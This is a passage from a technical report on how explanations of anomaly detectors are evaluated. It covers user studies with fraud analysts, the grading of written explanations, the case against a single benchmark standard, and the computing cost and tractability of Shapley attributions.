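| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 | 24% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 | 27% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 | 33% |
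| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 | 36% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 | – |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 | – |

In the 2021 study, the score made the analysts faster but lowered their accuracy to about that of a coin toss, and explanations seemed to restore most of the loss. The evidence for this benefit is thin. Jesus and colleagues count the drop in accuracy as significant at p = 0.08, though the usual threshold is 0.05, and none of the explainers differed significantly from the score alone.

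The apparent benefit disappeared in 2022, when no explainer significantly changed accuracy or regret compared with the score alone. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower.

The LIME row shows why accuracy is a poor measure here. It has the highest accuracy and the highest regret because the analysts approved more payments, so they blocked fewer customers but missed more frauds. The difference in regret between LIME and the score alone could be chance. An analyst who approved everything would have been 85% accurate, better than every row of the table. If frauds and honest payments were of similar value, her regret would have been about 13%, worse than every row.

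LIME also made the analysts most confident. They rated the information they had as high quality for 68% of payments with LIME, against 54% with the score alone. Despite this extra confidence, they passed about as many cases to senior colleagues as before. A bank that chose its explainer by asking these analysts would have picked LIME, which had the highest regret. Their preferences weren't stable either, since in 2021 they had rated LIME worst at helping them decide faster.

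Some of the slowdown may come from the design. The analysts saw SHAP before the other explainers and the placebos last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts gradually learned to ignore the explanations. The researchers also added 600 seconds for each case passed to a senior colleague. If the averages in the table include this penalty, as they seem to, about 6 of the 16 extra seconds with SHAP come from a slightly higher rate of such cases (3.2% instead of 2.2%). Both experiments also used the same three analysts.

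In interviews afterwards, the analysts said the explanations pointed them to parts of the payment data, but they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions. The explanations also gave them more to read, whereas they wanted a screen that used the explanation to save them from scanning the whole transaction.

These results may not carry over fully to anomaly detection. The retailer's model had learned from past frauds, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that it picked up the same signals the analysts already looked for. An anomaly detector can raise an alarm for a reason nobody has seen before. Analysts may need more help with such alarms, so explanations could plausibly be more useful there, but these experiments didn't test that.

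#### Newer security tools

Some claims of usefulness have weaker support. *PROVEX* (2025), which explains alerts about computer intrusions, bases its claim that the explanations are helpful on feedback from the developers' colleagues and the developers' own analysis. In one attack scenario, the explanation highlighted a web server that started a command shell, followed by reads of sensitive files. This matched the known attack, which is evidence that the explanation was correct, but not that such explanations help analysts catch more attacks or catch them sooner.

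*ContextBuddy* (2025) has a design better suited to that question. It compares the accuracy and speed of people who classify intrusion alerts alone, with one round of AI help, or with repeated help. But the help includes both guidance and SHAP explanations, so comparing it with working alone measures their combined effect.

### Explanations that mislead

Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked whether explanations help people notice when a detector is wrong. Their detector, CONVAD, estimates whether a product photograph shows each concept on a list, such as "hole" or "uneven tone", and calculates an anomaly score from those estimates. The explanation lists the concepts that contributed most. A second part of the detector produces a heat map and can raise an alarm by itself, but the concepts determined the result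 in about 90% of cases.

The study had 32 participants, all graduate students or researchers, who gave 582 responses. Each time, they saw a photograph, a prediction, an explanation and, if the system produced one, a heat map. They then said whether the prediction looked correct and whether the explanation was helpful. The researchers sorted the responses into three groups:

- **Effective:** the participant found the explanation at least partly helpful and judged the prediction correctly.
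- **Misleading:** the participant found it at least partly helpful but trusted a wrong prediction or rejected a right one.
- **Useless:** the participant found it unhelpful or couldn't decide about the prediction.

They compared CONVAD with AnomalyGPT and Anomaly-OV, which both write their explanations as text.

| System | Fully helpful | Effective | Misleading | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnomalyGPT | 33.2% | 33.2% | 18.4% | 48.4% |
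| Anomaly-OV | 59.2% | 60.7% | 11.7% | 27.6% |
| CONVAD | 55.6% | 73.5% | 3.1% | 23.5% |

People called Anomaly-OV's explanations fully helpful slightly more often than CONVAD's, but Anomaly-OV's misled them almost four times as often. A questionnaire about helpfulness alone would not have shown this difference. If each system received a third of the responses, Anomaly-OV's explanations misled people in about 23 cases and CONVAD's in about 6.

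Still, the rates partly measure how accurate the detectors are. If a participant believed every prediction and found every explanation helpful, a detector that is right 97% of the time would get 97% effective and 3% misleading, and one that is right 80% of the time would get 80% and 20%, even if both gave the same explanations. Each system in the study had its own natural share of wrong predictions. Measuring how often people believed the wrong predictions would be more informative.

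The study also had no condition without explanations. A participant who could already see that a bottle was broken would count towards "effective" if she called the explanation helpful out of politeness. The systems were mostly tested on different photographs, and participants saw no heat map for Anomaly-OV because it doesn't make one. Still, the definition of "misleading" is good, and researchers could easily add it to an experiment like the one Jesus and colleagues ran.

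An inspector can also correct a wrong concept in CONVAD's explanation, and the detector will recalculate its score. In a simulation with a version trained without real defects, detection improved for most products as more concepts were set to their correct values, but it got worse for transistors and toothbrushes.

The simulation probably makes the method look better than it is. The "correct" values came from a vision-language model (one that reads both images and text), and its instructions included whether each product was defective and what the defect was. The values may therefore reveal part of the answer, which an inspector who is still deciding whether a part is defective doesn't have.

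### Grading written explanations

Experiments with people are slow, and developers of language models produce thousands of new explanations, so many researchers grade the text instead of its effect on readers. Some check is necessary because the language models tested on SHAD named an affected measurement less often than random guessing would.

*AnomalyJev*, published in October 2026, breaks an explanation of a product photograph into claims and checks each one. A small language model reads only the text and answers a fixed list of multiple-choice questions about whether the text reports a defect, what type it is, and which of nine regions of the image it is in. A simple rule then compares the answers with the data set's labels and gives two scores.

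The correctness score, which *AnomalyJev* calls "faithfulness", is 1 if everything stated is right, 0.5 if one detail is wrong and 0.25 if two are. The completeness score for a defective product is 0.5 for the right verdict plus 0.25 each for the right defect type and location. Both scores are 0 if the verdict is wrong.

For a hazelnut with a crack at the top left, the explanation "Scratch at the top left" scores 0.5 for correctness and 0.75 for completeness. "There is a defect" scores a perfect 1 for correctness because it contains no wrong detail, but only 0.5 for completeness. A developer who optimised for correctness alone would end up with vague explanations.

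To test the scores, two experts rated 440 explanations from 11 models for correctness, and half of those explanations for completeness. The table shows the rank correlation between each grader and one of the experts, which is 1 if both put the explanations in the same order. The last two columns use a data set that *AnomalyJev* was not trained on.

| Grader | Correctness | Completeness | Correctness, new data | Completeness, new data |
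|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other expert | 0.98 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| AnomalyJev | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Word overlap with a reference text (ROUGE-L) | 0.31 | 0.25 | – | – |

Claude and Gemini, two large general-purpose models, received a photograph with the true defect marked and followed the experts' instructions. When the researchers asked them only for an overall rating, without criteria, agreement on correctness fell to 0.91. AnomalyJev agrees with the experts slightly less than the large models do, but it costs about $0.06 per 1,000 explanations, compared with $8.85 for Gemini.

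The agreement is less impressive than it looks because half of the 440 explanations concern products without a defect, where a grader only has to notice whether the text says "defect" or "no defect". Checking only that verdict gives a correlation of 0.87 for correctness across all the explanations. On physical defects such as scratches and cracks, AnomalyJev's correlation is 0.72 and the large models' is about 0.84.

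Both experts co-wrote the paper, and their instructions closely resemble the scoring rule, which also checks the verdict, the type and the location. High agreement therefore shows that software can apply this checklist about as consistently as a person can, but not that an inspector works better with a high-scoring explanation. The researchers warn that the scores shouldn't replace human quality control.

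#### Explanations of time series

Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny but Trusted*, trained a small vision-language model to find anomalies in plots of time series and explain them. Six volunteers read two explanations for each of 25 plots, one from the trained model and one from the same model before training, without knowing which was which. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on four questions: whether its claims were visible in the plot, whether it named the right type of anomaly, whether it avoided unsupported claims, and whether it gave enough detail to justify the decision.

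The average rating rose from about 2.0 before training to 3.8 after it. In 112 cases, the same volunteer rated both explanations of the same plot. The trained model's explanation got the higher rating in 104 of them (93%), the untrained model's in 4, and 4 were ties.

Zhou and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to choose between the two models' explanations for 740 time series. It preferred the trained model's explanations in only 69.6% of cases. The volunteers saw different samples and answered different questions, so this result doesn't show that they and GPT-4o would disagree about the same explanations. The volunteers also saw the true anomaly shaded in the plot, while GPT-4o saw the plot without shading. A grader who doesn't know where the anomaly is can easily prefer a fluent description of the wrong part of the series.

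The volunteers' ratings probably reflect better detection as well as better writing. About 22% of the stretches the model flagged were within 100 time steps of a real anomaly before training, and about 72% were after. An explanation of a normal stretch is bound to get low marks for the type of anomaly, however well it describes the plot. The researchers had also selected the training explanations for clarity and for claims visible in the plot, qualities close to those the volunteers rated.

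An analyst with a new alarm has no shaded area showing where the real anomaly is. To measure usefulness, the study would have to remove the shading and test whether people decide more accurately or faster with the explanation than with the flagged stretch alone.

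## Why these tests have not become one standard

In the 2023 journal version of their survey, Li and colleagues wrote that the question of how to evaluate explanations of anomalies "remains unanswered". They also found no consensus on what makes a good method. They listed six desirable properties, including comprehensibility and scalability, but left the practical evaluation to each application.

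In *Unifying VXAI* (2025), Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues found 362 publications with measures of explanation quality for all kinds of AI models. They sorted the measures into 41 groups and concluded that the field still has no standard protocol. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) lists the lack of consensus and standard procedures among the open problems. It also cites a review in which 97% of papers said explanations serve users, though most of those included no user study. In October 2026, Stanzione and colleagues compared nine earlier time-series benchmarks, and only *Exathlon* tested explanations.

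### The argument against a single standard

The field may simply be young. But there is also an argument that no single test could serve everyone:

1. Correctness, faithfulness and usefulness can conflict.
2. Correctness depends on the user's definition of an anomaly, which varies by application.
3. Ordinary benchmarks label which records are anomalous, but not why.
4. Every measure involves choices that can reverse a comparison.
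5. Many measures were built for classifiers and assume classes, which anomalies lack.

These premises differ in strength. Researchers can fix a shortage of labels, for example, but a conflict between goals would remain however much data they collected.

### Conflicting goals

*Can I trust my anomaly detection system?* (2024) shows four photographs of faulty screws that a detector correctly flagged. The explanations gave the highest shares to areas without faults. In one photograph, both LIME and SHAP gave low shares to the damaged side of the thread. As with the contaminated bottle in the Clever Hans study, a correctness test would penalise these explanations even if they describe the detector accurately.

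Li and colleagues combine the two goals in one property, "fidelity", which they define as agreement among the user's, the detector's and the explainer's definitions of an anomaly. If a detector flags screws for the wrong reason, no explanation can have high fidelity, because the user's and the detector's definitions already disagree.

Even two aspects of correctness can get different ratings. In the expert ratings for *AnomalyJev*, the correlation between correctness and completeness was 0.79 overall but only 0.67 for defective products given the right verdict, mostly because some explanations were accurate but vague.

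So the goals conflict, which rules out a single score, but a standard could still report several, just as cars have separate ratings for fuel consumption and crash safety.

### Different users and missing labels

Ruff and colleagues define normal behaviour relative to "a given task or application", so the right explanation for the same record can change with the task. For the bank's flagged payment, a fraud team might accept "amount and price level", while a team looking for data-entry errors might want only the price level. In the earlier calculation, this change in the answer key changed which of three exact attributions scored best. A public benchmark must use one key, so its results may not hold for users who would pick the other.

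Labels for checking explanations are also scarce. None of the nine benchmarks in Stanzione and colleagues' comparison marks which measurements an anomaly affects. Tritscher and colleagues could choose from many anomaly data sets, but most lacked ground-truth explanations.

This is changing, however. Besides SHAD and the fraud data, researchers can now use a benchmark of digital circuits, described in *Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth*. An algorithm finds the influential features of each anomaly in a circuit's truth table. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so a row with inputs 1 and 0 and output 1 is wrong. The second input conflicts with the output, and the first is irrelevant because a single 0 already makes the correct output 0. These features form an exact answer key because the circuit follows an exact rule. Banks have no exact rule for normal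 payments, so good results on circuits may not carry over to payment data.

More labels would mainly help with correctness. According to the 2025 review from DFKI, the German AI research centre, human annotations reflect what people expect, not how a model decides. Testers who compare explanations with these annotations usually assume that an accurate model decides for the intended reasons. The screw example shows that this assumption can fail for anomaly detectors.

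### A test with four measures

*Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process* (Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues, 2024) scored several explainers on several measures. Cold rolling thins a steel strip by passing it through a series of rollers. The researchers simulated 20,000 records, each with 42 features, from a mill with four sets of rollers, and made 3% of the records anomalous.

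They trained eight detectors and explained the anomalies with three methods, each in two settings:

- **SHAP**, with 100 or 20 background records.
- **LIME**, with all 42 features or at most ten.
- **Counterfactuals**, which search for a similar record with a low anomaly score, using either of two search algorithms. The difference between the two records serves as the attribution.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
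|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Replace 20 random features, 100 times, and correlate the change in score with the replaced features' total share | SHAP best for all eight detectors |
| Stability | Largest change in the explanation, relative to the change in the record, over ten similar records | SHAP best for most detectors |
| Compactness | Entropy of the shares, which is 0 if one feature gets everything | LIME with ten features did well; most others were close to the maximum |
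| Time | Seconds per explanation | Counterfactuals slowest; SHAP much faster with 20 background records |

SHAP led on faithfulness and mostly on stability, but LIME with ten features gave shorter explanations. Limiting LIME to ten features made its explanations more compact but much less stable, so which LIME setting is better depends on the measure.

LIME's explanations are more compact partly because they use fewer features. Entropy can reach ln 42 = 3.74 with 42 features but only ln 10 = 2.30 with ten. A compact explanation is also not always better. A motor failure changes only one feature, and some of SHAP's explanations of such failures were suitably compact. But when the mill thins the steel by the wrong amount at each stage, many features change, and a short explanation has to leave some of them out. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) reports a similar trade-off outside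 anomaly detection. Layerwise relevance propagation tended to credit very few features, which made its explanations simple but less faithful and less stable.

SHAP's lead on faithfulness also needs qualifying, because the test replaces features with typical values and measures the change in score, which is close to how SHAP computes its shares. A counterfactual's differences aren't shares of the score. The nearest payment that the bank's detector scores at 0 is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the flagged payment differs from it by 1.5, −1.5 and 1. Setting each feature to its average lowers the score by 8, 5 and 1. The correlation between these two lists is 0.07, but it rises to 0.90 if we drop the minus sign. Jakubowski and colleagues, whose counterfactuals usually came last, describe the attribution only as a difference, so it's unclear how they treated signs.

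An explanation can also be faithful to a poor detector. SHAP was the most faithful explainer even for half-space trees, a detector whose alarms were false 96% of the time. The researchers define faithfulness as agreement with both the model's decision and expert knowledge, but their measure tests only agreement with the model's decision.

### Choices that change the winner

Jakubowski and colleagues found SHAP clearly ahead of LIME in a rolling-mill study, while Tritscher and colleagues found the two about level on fraud cases. These results don't contradict each other, because the rolling-mill study measured faithfulness and the fraud study measured correctness, with different detectors, data and reference values.

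In Tritscher and colleagues' study, whether LIME or SHAP scored higher depended on whether the measure was ROC area or cosine similarity. On the 86 fraud cases, this reversal could easily be chance. SHAP trailed by 1.3 points on ROC area, but its scores varied so much between cases (a standard deviation of 17.1 points) that the standard error of the difference is larger, at about 1.9 points. On the 57 photographs of wire mesh, the reversal looks real. SHAP led by 7.9 points on ROC area, nearly three standard errors, and trailed by 16.2 points on cosine similarity, almost nine standard errors.

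The choice of reference values can affect test results more than the choice of explainer. On the fraud cases, SHAP did much worse than LIME when SHAP's reference was the nearest normal record, but much better than LIME when it was the nearby point with the lowest anomaly score. A researcher could therefore report a clear win for either method, depending on the reference used.

Stability results depend on whether researchers look at typical or extreme cases. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) compared KernelSHAP, LIME and feature ablation, which removes one feature at a time. KernelSHAP was the least robust of the three, but its worst cases were milder than those of feature ablation. Jakubowski and colleagues measured only the worst case around each record, and SHAP was usually the most stable method by that measure.

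Test designers must also choose a ranking depth, the number of top-ranked features to check. Suppose three features are truly anomalous. One explainer ranks them 1st, 5th and 6th, and another ranks them 2nd, 3rd and 4th. The first explainer scores higher if only the top feature is checked, but the second scores higher if the top three are checked, with two correct features to the first's one. *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics* (2025) found that the explanations of three network intrusion detectors matched the expected features better when fewer top features were checked. Those detectors were classifiers trained on labelled attacks, but tests of anomaly detectors require the same choice of depth.

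### What general toolkits cover

Researchers don't have to program these measures themselves. By Dembinsky and colleagues' count, Quantus, a widely used toolkit, offers 27 measures for attributions, and OpenXAI offers 11, for faithfulness and stability. Quantus covers six areas:

- **Faithfulness** to the model.
- **Robustness**, which this report calls stability.
- **Localisation**, or whether the largest shares fall inside a region that people have marked.
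- **Complexity**, such as the number of features with a large share.
- **Axiomatic properties**, such as shares that add up to the right total.
- **Randomisation**, or whether the explanation changes when testers scramble the model.

Many measures designed for classification can also be calculated for anomaly detection, because they need only a model that returns a number, such as an anomaly score. But Li and colleagues warn that extending measures from classification to anomaly detection isn't straightforward, and this is partly true of the calculations. When Jakubowski and colleagues applied published measures of faithfulness, stability and compactness to eight detectors, they had to create artificial neighbours for the stability test, since anomalies lie where there are few real records.

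However, the results are harder to interpret. In an example from Tritscher and colleagues, average colours remove the evidence for "dog" from a photograph, but on the wire mesh they can create a new anomaly. Some randomisation tests also compare the explanations for two classes, but a detector with a single score has no second class to compare.

Anomaly scores also have no common scale, whereas classifiers usually report probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose the bank's detector reported the square root of its current score, with a threshold of 3 instead of 9. It would flag the same payments. In the deletion test, the score of the flagged payment would fall from 3.16 to 1.41, 1 and 0, instead of from 10 to 2, 1 and 0. The area under the curve, divided by the starting score, would be 1.26 instead of 0.80. The explanation would look much worse, although it ranked the features in the same order.

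Users of a toolkit must also choose among its measures. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) surveyed 43 researchers, 46.5% of whom had compared explanations with expert knowledge in their project. The paper lists the formal definition of an explanation as an open problem. Without an agreed definition, two groups can use the same toolkit and still test different things.

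### The case for an imperfect convention

The best objection to this is that detection research has similar problems but uses shared benchmarks anyway. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) covers more than twenty measures of detection accuracy and finds that which ones are suitable depends on the task. Some measures are ten times better than others at distinguishing a real detector from random guessing. Yet researchers compare detectors on collections such as ADBench, and the comparisons are often informative.

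One reason is that different measures rank detectors fairly similarly. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026) ranked six detectors with several measures and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.68, so ties aside, two measures agreed on the order of about 84% of detector pairs. They agreed less often on the top detector, which differed on 63% of the time series even among the measures that the study recommends.

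A shared test can also be useful even if its data are flawed. *When Identical Rows Disagree* (2026) found that 51.4% of the detection data sets it examined had identical records in the training and test data. Adjusting for repeated records barely changed the detector rankings, with a tau of 0.93, though the best detector changed on 30 data sets.

This objection shows that disagreement about details doesn't prevent a useful convention. Researchers could agree on a reference value and a ranking depth, as they have agreed on other arbitrary settings. But detection measures all score how well a detector finds the labelled anomalies, and most of them favour the same detectors. Explanation benchmarks lack this advantage because an explanation can answer several questions. On the screws, an explanation that better shows what the detector responded to is worse at showing what is wrong with the screw,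 so a convention that averaged the two scores would be hard to use.

Conventions can also hide problems, as detection benchmarks show. Röchner and colleagues, whose trivial detector did so well on ADBench, propose grouping similar applications into scenarios and choosing how to evaluate a detector, including its preprocessing and settings, for each scenario. The same approach would suit explanations. Card fraud, failing servers and damaged products could each have their own answer keys and reference values, with separate scores for correctness and faithfulness. Several modest standards of this kind seem achievable, unlike a single ranking of explainers for all purposes.

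### What a study should report

Until such standards exist, studies can at least be comparable if researchers report their choices. A minimum report on an explainer would state:

- whether it explains the detector or the data, and whether the study measures correctness, faithfulness or usefulness
- the detector, its accuracy, its preprocessing and the scale of its scores
- how the researchers chose the explained records, and whether these include false alarms
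- the explainer's settings and reference values, and how its output becomes a list of shares, including the treatment of negative values
- the test's own reference values, the number of features it replaces and the number of repetitions
- for correctness, who made the answer key, whether it lists causes or symptoms, and how many features it contains
- the exact measure, including any ranking depth, and the spread of results across records
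- the result of a random explanation in the same test
- for usefulness, how well people decided with the score alone
- the time and the number of detector queries per explanation

The rolling-mill study meets much of this list. It reports the accuracy of each detector, the number of replaced features, the source of the reference values and the hardware used for the timings. But it has no random explanation as a control, so although the results show that SHAP beat LIME, they don't show how far either was above chance.

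Researchers could also publish their attributions, along with the records and the trained detector. Others could then apply a different measure or reference value to the same explanations and find out whether two studies' results differ because of the explainers or only because of the tests.

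## Why Shapley attributions become expensive on large data

Scoring a payment takes one query to the detector, but explaining the score with Shapley values requires running the detector on many altered copies of the payment. With 50 features, the usual method needs more than 200,000 queries for one explanation. Li and colleagues ask whether an explanation method can handle large input data and large models, and for Shapley values the answer depends on what is large.

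### What the cost depends on

KernelSHAP samples coalitions and fills in the missing features from a set of background records. The number of detector queries is roughly

queries = records to explain × coalitions per record × background records

and multiplying by the time per query gives the computing time.

| What grows | Effect on computing time |
|---|---|
| Records to explain | Proportional |
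| Features | Doubles with each extra feature for exact values; changes little if the explainer samples coalitions, but the error can grow |
| Background records | Proportional |
| Length of the time window | Multiplies the number of features and the number of windows that contain the anomaly |
| Time per query | Proportional |

The formula doesn't include the number of records in the database. Explaining one payment takes no longer for a bank with a billion old payments than for one with a million, unless the bank's detector gets slower with more training data. A simple nearest-neighbour detector does get slower, because it compares each new record with every training record.

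The flagged payment with three features has eight coalitions. The bank already has the score of the full coalition, which is the payment itself. The value of the empty coalition is the average score of the background records, which the bank can compute once for all payments. That leaves six coalitions, so an exact explanation with 100 background records takes 600 new queries.

Fifty features form 2⁵⁰ coalitions, or about 10¹⁵. At 10 microseconds per query, evaluating them all against a single reference payment would take about 357 years. In the experiments for *T-Explainer* (2024), a gradient-based explanation method, exact computation was impossible beyond 16 features, which form 65,536 coalitions.

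KernelSHAP therefore uses a sample. According to the documentation of SHAP, the default sample size is 2d + 2,048, where d is the number of features. Up to 11 features, that is enough to cover every coalition. For 50 features it gives 2,148 coalitions, and with 100 background records

2,148 × 100 = 214,800 queries per explanation

The factor of 100 is easy to miss because the documentation describes the setting as the number of times to re-evaluate the model for each prediction. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the guide to another implementation, more clearly describes it as the number of subsets. The course notes *SHAP Computation* include code, checked against the SHAP library, that copies the whole background set once for every sampled coalition.

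Shapley attributions can be slow to compute even on a small data set. In an example from InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations*, the software prints a warning that using 455 background records could make it slow. The data set has only 569 patients and 30 features, but with the default settings each explanation would need about 959,000 model queries. SHAP's documentation suggests using the whole training set as the background only for small problems, and a single reference or a few cluster centres for larger ones.

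### Time windows

Many time-series detectors score a window of recent measurements, so each measurement at each moment can count as a feature. The storage system in the SHAD benchmark has 171 measurements, taken once a minute, so a one-hour window contains 10,260 values. For a window of that size, KernelSHAP would draw 22,568 coalitions by default. With 100 background windows, one explanation takes 2.26 million queries, and each query is slower because the detector has to read an hour of data.

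Memory can become a limit before computing time does. Software that builds all the altered windows at once, as the code in the course notes would, needs a table of 2.26 million rows and 10,260 columns. At eight bytes per number, that table takes up 185 gigabytes.

Windows also overlap. If the detector scores a new window every minute, a fault that lasts 30 minutes appears in 89 one-hour windows, and explaining all of them takes about 200 million queries. Explaining only the highest-scoring window avoids most of these queries but shows only part of how the fault developed. *C-SHAP for time series* (2025) instead reduces the number of features by explaining a prediction with a few high-level concepts, so it can compute the Shapley values exactly.

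### Explaining only the flagged records

Even if only the anomalies need explaining, Shapley attributions can take far more queries than scoring the whole dataset. Suppose a bank scores a million payments a day, each with 50 features, and flags 1,000 of them. Explaining the flagged payments takes 214.8 million queries, about 215 times as many as scoring all million payments.

| Task | Queries | Time at 10 microseconds | Time at 1 millisecond |
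|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1,000,000 payments | 1 million | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Explain one alarm | 214,800 | 2.1 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
| Explain 1,000 alarms | 214.8 million | 36 minutes | 60 hours |

Explaining the flagged records generally takes as much computation as scoring all the records when one in 214,800 is flagged. A bank that processes a million payments a day would have to flag fewer than five of them to keep explanation from taking more computation than scoring.

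With a fast detector, the objection is still mostly right, because the explanations take only 36 minutes of computing a day. With the slower detector, one machine can explain about 400 alarms a day, so 600 more would join the queue every day. But each alarm can be explained independently, so three machines would be enough. Running many queries in one batch can also greatly reduce the computing time per query. The bank's problem is then more about money and waiting time than feasibility. In the 2022 experiment, fraud analysts took about 80 seconds to make a decision from the payment data, less than half the time needed to explain one alarm from the slower detector.

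Alarms also tend to come in bursts. In the network data that Roshan and Zafar used to test their autoencoders, 40,000 of 137,718 records belong to a denial-of-service attack. Explaining each one at 214,800 queries would take about 24 hours even at 10 microseconds per query, and the operator needs to know within minutes what is happening. She could explain only a few dozen records, since those from one attack often resemble each other, but someone would first have to select them.

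Some tasks also need explanations of unflagged records. A bank may want to know why its detector missed a fraud, or which features matter most across all payments. Explaining all one million records would take about 25 days at 10 microseconds per query.

### When exact values are feasible

Trying every coalition of 50 features means trying 2⁵⁰ coalitions, but sometimes there is a shortcut. Suppose the score is a sum of terms like (a − p)², each involving at most two features. Because Shapley values are additive, we can calculate each feature's share of each term separately and add up the shares. There are 1,225 pairs of features and four coalitions per pair, so 4,900 small calculations give the exact answer. But this shortcut requires the formula for the score, and KernelSHAP has access only to the scores themselves.

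Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, worked out which models allow such shortcuts. Their main result is that, when the features are independent, computing a model's Shapley values is as hard as computing its average output, up to a polynomial factor (one that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size instead of doubling with each feature).

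One direction is simple. The shares add up to the record's score minus the average score, so anyone who has the shares can work out the average. The other direction is more surprising, and the flagged payment shows how it works, with the average payment as the reference:

1. All coalitions of the same size have the same weight in the Shapley formula, so only their total value matters. With the amount at its observed value of 2, the totals are 4 with neither of the other two features, 9 + 5 = 14 with one of them, and 10 with both.
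2. These totals also follow from averages. Give the price level and the hour their observed values at random, each with probability z / (1 + z), and compute the average score. Multiplied by (1 + z)², it equals 4 + 14z + 10z².
3. For z = 1, 2 and 3, the average scores are 7, 8 and 8.5. These three numbers are enough to solve for 4, 14 and 10.
4. With the amount at its reference value of 0, the same procedure gives totals of 0, 2 and 2. The differences are 4, 12 and 8, and weighting them by ⅓, ⅙ and ⅓ gives the amount's share, 6.

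For 50 features, this takes 100 averages per feature instead of 10¹⁵ coalition values. The running time then depends on how hard each average is to compute. For a decision tree it is easy, because the average is the sum of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching that leaf. For some other common models it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P, a large class of counting problems. A polynomial-time method for any #P-hard problem would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

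| How the features are distributed | Exact values in polynomial time | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | Linear regression, decision trees, random forests and other sums of trees | Logistic regression, neural networks with sigmoid units, naive Bayes classifiers (all #P-hard) |
| One feature influences all the others, which are otherwise independent | – | Even a model that just returns that one feature (NP-hard) |
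| As in the rows of a given data set | – | Even models that just return one feature (#P-hard) |

The last two rows concern conditional Shapley values. With ordinary background filling, exact values for trees remain feasible to compute for any background set. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) therefore gives separate results for single references, background filling and conditional values.

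In *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2020) study models with only yes-or-no inputs and outputs, built from "and", "or" and "not". They prove that, if features are independent, exact Shapley values take polynomial time to compute for models that are decomposable and deterministic. A model is decomposable if the parts joined by an "and" never share a feature, and deterministic if the parts joined by an "or" can never both be true.

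For example, a bank might flag a payment if it is large and made at a cheap shop, or if it is not large and made late at night. If 10% of payments are large, 30% are at cheap shops and 5% are late at night, the rule flags 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 7.5% of payments. We can multiply because the features are separate and independent, and add because no payment is both large and not large. If either property is missing, the problem becomes #P-hard. Arenas and colleagues note that some random forests and neural networks can be converted into circuits with both properties, but the conversion can itself take a lot of computation.

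The theorems describe the worst case for computing exact values. They don't prove that anyone has to try all 2⁵⁰ coalitions, and an approximation may take little computation.

Whether exact Shapley values are feasible to compute for an anomaly detector can depend on which of its outputs is explained. An isolation forest averages the number of splits needed to isolate a record over its trees. That average is a sum of trees, so its exact Shapley values are feasible to compute when the features are independent. The usual anomaly score is an exponential function of the average, which the result for sums of trees doesn't cover. An analyst can explain the average instead, because it puts the records in the same order. Similarly, the probabilities from logistic regression are hard to explain exactly, but the log-odds are easy because they are a weighted sum of the features.

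### Measured running times

Exact Shapley values can be slow to compute even where the theory is favourable. In *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning*, Sharma, Mirzan and colleagues (2020) timed two explainers on a random forest that predicts how long database jobs should run. TreeExplainer, SHAP's method for tree models, took 3.44 seconds per record. TreeInterpreter, which considers only the order of features along the path the record takes through each tree, took 0.058 seconds. At those rates, explaining 1,000 alarms would take about 57 minutes with TreeExplainer and 58 seconds with TreeInterpreter.

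The forest had 200 trees with up to 20 levels of splits. According to Sharma and colleagues, the running time of both methods grows in proportion to trees × leaves × depth². A tree with six levels of splits has at most 64 leaves, while one with 20 can have about a million, though never more leaves than training records. A deep forest can therefore take longer to explain when it is trained on more data. Because the formula is the same for both methods, it doesn't predict the 59-fold difference in their speed.

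TreeExplainer, the slower method, wasn't more accurate either. The researchers compared pairs of jobs that differed in only one of three system settings, such as the available memory. TreeInterpreter attributed the change in predicted running time to the right setting in 76% of cases on average, and TreeExplainer in 64%. When the researchers artificially altered a setting in the data, the figures were 82% and 61%. These results come from one 2020 case study. TreeExplainer averages over many orders of features partly to guarantee consistency, which the study didn't measure.

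Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) report one of the largest computing loads in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*. They examined whether business researchers can use SHAP to learn about the world rather than about a model. They used 81 small, simulated data sets, each with 5,000 records and 10 to 30 features. For each data set, they explained 22 models on 100 records and six altered copies of each record, which came to about 1.25 million explanations.

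One SHAP explanation took an average of 30 seconds for 12 of the models and 90 seconds for the other 10. Computing all the SHAP explanations took about 27.6 days on an 80-core server running up to 30 processes at once, and would have taken more than two years with a single process. LIME took 0.1 seconds per explanation and finished in a little over an hour. Wang and colleagues used only 100 records because they considered full test sets infeasible, so SHAP's computation time also limits how thoroughly researchers can test explainers.

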